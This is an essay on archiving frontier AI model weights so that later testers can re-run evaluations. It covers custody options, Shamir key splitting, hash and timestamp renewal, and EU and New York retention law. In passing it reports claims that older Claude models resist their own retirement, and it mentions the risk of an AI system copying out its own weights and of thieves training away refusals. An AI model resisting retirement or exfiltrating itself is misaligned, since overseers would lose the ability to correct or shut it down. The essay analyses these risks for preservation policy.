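In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz called the commitment an excellent first step and said he knew of no other lab that had done as much. He saw a risk in preserving the weights only for the company's lifetime, and suggested that Anthropic also commit to handing them to someone else if it closed. He thought it unreasonable to ask Anthropic to publish the weights, because they would reveal trade secrets.

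Mowshowitz also wanted outsiders to keep some access, even if it was slow and expensive. He described two costs. Engineers have to keep an old model compatible with changing systems, and the company has to either reserve chips for it or start them up on request. An archive for occasional safety tests could avoid most of the chip cost, because testers can wait a few days. The compatibility cost is much the same as the engineering time that dominated the package's budget.

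Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, accepted most of the reasons for keeping old models but argued that Anthropic should not have promised to keep them. Suppose Anthropic discovers, a year after releasing a model, that the model can help build biological weapons. Anthropic would need to be able to shut it down quickly, and keeping the weights might be reckless because criminals could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. Haggstrom considers this situation likely enough that nobody should promise to preserve every model.

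This is a good argument against an unconditional promise, but deletion has a drawback too. Investigators would most want to re-test a model with an undetected dangerous ability, to learn why the original evaluation missed it. A reader commenting on the essay suggested moving such a model to a maximum-security site with no network connection, studying it there, and deleting it on a fixed date. That seems better than either extreme, since the developer can delete the weights later but can't restore them once they're gone.

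Writing for the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) raises a different objection in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, arguing that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to their own retirement, so withdrawing them is disrespectful and may harm the alignment of later models. A sealed archive would not resolve this objection, because the models would still be out of service. But the essay also reports that newer models are much less averse than older ones, and researchers can check that comparison only if the older models still run.

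### Secrecy and readability

Archivists usually want files to be as easy as possible for future readers to open. The Swiss Federal Archives' *SIARD-2.2 Format Specification* (2021) therefore forbids passwords and encryption in SIARD files. If an archive loses the key to an encrypted file, it can't read the file, even if every bit survives. An archive has to protect confidential records in a database by controlling who can enter the building or log in instead.

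That may not be enough for the weights of a leading model. A thief who has them can run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. Copying two terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes less than four and a half hours. Keeping the only archival copies on tape in a vault prevents theft over a network, but an employee could still carry out a whole model on a cartridge in a coat pocket. Encryption makes a stolen cartridge useless without the key, but if the archive loses the key, it can't read the tape either.

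An archive can limit the damage by encrypting as little as possible. In the package described earlier, the format definitions, the chip simulator and most of the harness contain nothing secret, so anyone should be able to read them. The weights need protection, as do any transcripts in which the model gave working instructions for a weapon. The reference outputs need it too, because detailed numbers from inside a model can help someone copy it. The developer can still publish a checksum of the encrypted parts, which reveals nothing useful about the weights. If someone produces a file in 2056 and says it is the 2026 model, anyone can check it against the published checksum.

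The need for secrecy also declines over time. By 2056, a model from 2026 will probably be far weaker than freely available software, and its trade secrets will be worthless. Archives routinely close sensitive government papers for a few decades and then open them, and could treat weights the same way. An expert should still review each model before its release, because a recipe for a pathogen may still work after 30 years.

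### Four ways to hold the weights

The simplest arrangement is to leave everything with the developer. It already guards the weights and has the original system, so nothing dangerous has to be moved. It is also the only arrangement that any major developer is known to use for closed models. But in the example of the disputed 3 percent, the developer is accused of inventing the results, so a court would be unlikely to want it to be the only keeper of the evidence. The developer might also go bankrupt or be bought by an owner with no interest in old models.

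A second possibility is escrow, in which an independent firm holds a sealed copy and releases it only under agreed conditions. Companies already do this with ordinary software. A bank that depends on a small supplier's program may insist that the supplier deposit the source code, so that the bank can maintain the program if the supplier fails. For a model, the contract could allow release if the developer closes, if a court orders it or on a fixed date. An escrow firm has no stake in the test results, but like the developer, it may not last 30 years. Rebuilding the model every five years as a drill would also require breaking the seal, so the contract would have to let a vetted team open the package on isolated machines.

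Escrow for leading AI models seems to exist only as a suggestion. *Proposal*, a post on Google's developer forum, asked the company to put Gemini 2.5 in escrow before retiring it in June 2026, and to release the weights under a licence for research and preservation.

A national archive or library is more likely to last. Many countries have legal deposit laws, which require publishers to send the national library a copy of each book, and a parliament could extend such a law to models. But few libraries can defend themselves against a determined attacker. Criminals broke into the British Library's systems in October 2023 and published hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A defence laboratory has better security, but it might use a dangerous model instead of storing it, and foreign governments would not trust it with their companies' weights. No public archive appears to hold a closed commercial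 model. Theft matters much less for open-weight models, because their weights are already public, and a library could start collecting them today.

Outside researchers don't need a copy of the weights, whoever holds them. They could send the custodian a test and get back the model's answers, just as statistical offices let researchers analyse confidential records in a secure room without taking the data home. This would be enough for most new tests, but someone who suspects the custodian of running a different model would also need an observer to check the files and watch the run.

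### Splitting the key

The fourth way divides control of the weights, and it works with any of the other three. The archive encrypts the weights with a key of 32 bytes and splits the key among several trustees, so that no single one can open the package. The standard method is secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. To let any two of three trustees recover a secret number *s*, the archive picks a random number *a* and gives trustee *i* the share

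*f*(*i*) = *s* + *a* × *i* (mod *p*)

where *p* is a prime number and "mod *p*" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. Suppose *s* is 7, *a* is 3 and *p* is 11. The shares are 10, 2 and 5. The first two trustees know that *f* changes by 2 − 10 = −8 from one trustee to the next, which is 3 (mod 11), so they can subtract 3 from 10 and get 7. The first trustee alone learns nothing, because for every possible secret from 0 to 10 there is exactly one *a* that would have produced a share of 10.

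To let any three trustees open the package together, but no fewer, the archive adds a term with *i*² to the formula that generates the shares. Suppose there are five trustees, and each has a 20 percent chance of losing its share over 30 years. The archive loses the key only if at least three shares disappear. If the losses are independent, the probability of this is about 6 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single holder. If each trustee independently has a 5 percent chance of leaking its share, the probability that at least three leak is about 0.1 percent.

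The trustees could be the developer, a national archive, a court, a university and an escrow firm, preferably in more than one country. The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that they are independent, because a war or a change in the law could affect several at once. The trustees should meet for every drill to check for missing shares while enough remain to make new ones.

Organizations outside AI have long used key splitting. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain name system, has used a version of it since 2010 to protect the backup of that system's most important signing key. Nobody appears to have used key splitting to archive an AI model.

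### How proof wears out

A file from 2026 is useful as evidence in 2056 only if people can be sure that nobody has changed it. Checksums and digital signatures provide this assurance today, but only because attackers can't yet do certain calculations.

SIARD still permits two old types of checksum, MD5 and SHA-1. Researchers can produce collisions for both, meaning two different files with the same checksum. They first did so for MD5 in 2004 and for SHA-1 in 2017. Making a new file that matches an existing file's checksum is harder, and nobody has a practical way to do it. An old MD5 checksum can therefore still reveal that an intruder has replaced a file, as long as the original was not built to collide with another.

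MD5 doesn't protect against fraud by the person who made the file. A dishonest developer could prepare two sets of weights with the same MD5 checksum, deposit the well-behaved model and keep the other for later. Making the checksums match would require a few hundred bytes of meaningless data in each file, which nobody would notice among trillions of weights. This kind of fraud matters in a dispute about the developer's own honesty. The model package uses SHA-512, which has no known collisions, but MD5 had none in 1995 either, so SHA-512 could also become vulnerable while the package is in storage.

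A broken signature method is worse, because anyone could then sign a new file in the developer's name and give it an old date. A timestamp can prevent this. An independent service receives a checksum, adds the date and signs both. If the archive gets a new timestamp before the old method fails, the proof can outlast the methods it uses:

```
2026:  T1 = timestamp of checksum1(package)
2036:  T2 = timestamp of checksum2(package + T1)
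2046:  T3 = timestamp of checksum3(package + T1 + T2)
```

In 2056, an expert starts with T3, whose methods are still sound. T3 proves that the package, T1 and T2 all existed in 2046. Nobody could forge a T2 in 2046, so T2 must be genuine, and it proves that the package and T1 existed in 2036. By the same reasoning, T1 proves that the package existed in 2026, even if anyone can forge a T1 by 2056. But if the archive skips the renewal in 2036 and somebody breaks the first method in 2040, no timestamp made after that can repair the chain.

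Evidence Record Syntax, a 2007 internet standard, specifies how to store such a chain. If only the signature method is at risk of being broken, the archive can timestamp the old timestamp. If the checksum method is at risk, the archive has to read the whole package again to compute a new one, which takes about an hour and a quarter for 2.3 TB at 500 megabytes per second. A drill reads all the data anyway, so every drill could include a renewal. The archive can also combine the checksums of many packages under one timestamp. For 1,000 packages, the proof for any one needs only ten extra checksums.

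A disclosure in December 2026 showed why an archive can't wait for a clear warning. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that researchers at each company, working separately on unreleased models, had found mathematical flaws in some of the internet's cryptography. The flaws have existed for as long as the methods have. The companies say that the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards institute, which use different mathematics. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

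The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, so an archivist can't tell from it whether a package's signature is at risk. Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, and they point out that other countries have research labs too. A timestamp is proof only if nobody could forge it on the date it shows, and outsiders don't know from what date to doubt the affected methods. The safest course is to renew all signatures and timestamps now with a post-quantum method, and to add a second method based on different mathematics. The archive can also send its checksums to several libraries or print them in a newspaper, because even an attacker who can break the cryptography would find it hard to alter a thousand paper copies.

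Encryption is harder to renew. If someone breaks the method that protects the weights, the archive can re-encrypt its own copies, but a thief who took a copy in 2030 can still open it in 2045. An encrypted tape therefore needs nearly as much physical protection as an unencrypted one. A similar breakthrough would not defeat the splitting of the key, because a trustee with too few shares lacks the information needed to reconstruct it, however powerful the computer.

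### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly regulated documents. The table shows how long developers have to keep them under the main European and New York rules.

| Rules | What developers must keep | How long |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs | At least six months |
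| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | Model documentation, including descriptions of evaluations and their results | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| New York's RAISE Act, first version | Tests and results, in enough detail for others to replicate the procedure | While the model is deployed, plus five years |
| New York's RAISE Act, current version | The full text of documents published with redactions | Five years |

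The European code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Evaluations should be reproducible under the code, which is close to the aim of the package, but it has no provision for preserving the model so that they can be re-run. A ten-year retention period would also cover a 2026 model's records only until 2036.

The Commission has stronger powers over models that still run. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts, to check the developer's compliance or investigate serious risks. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. These powers have applied since August 2026. However, the Act doesn't forbid developers from deleting a model, and the Commission can't evaluate a model that has been deleted.

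New York came closest to requiring what a later tester would need. According to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*, the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, where reasonably possible. But this covered only the test procedure, so five years after a closed model was withdrawn, a third party would have had the instructions without a model to run the test on.

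The governor signed that version in December 2025 but had negotiated changes, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the old article and drops the duty to keep replicable records. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is much closer to California's SB 53. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but New York's also requires a link to the state.

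Under the new text, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They must also describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but they don't have to keep those weights. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. Penalties for a large developer are up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. To prove that a published result was false, the attorney general might well want to repeat the test, which would be possible only if the developer had chosen to keep the model.

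The New York office that enforces the law may consider further reporting and publication requirements, so it might be able to restore the requirement for replicable test records. A duty to preserve a working model would probably need a new law. Courts can order a company to preserve evidence once a lawsuit has begun or is likely, and such an order could cover weights and code. It would come too late if the developer had deleted them years earlier.
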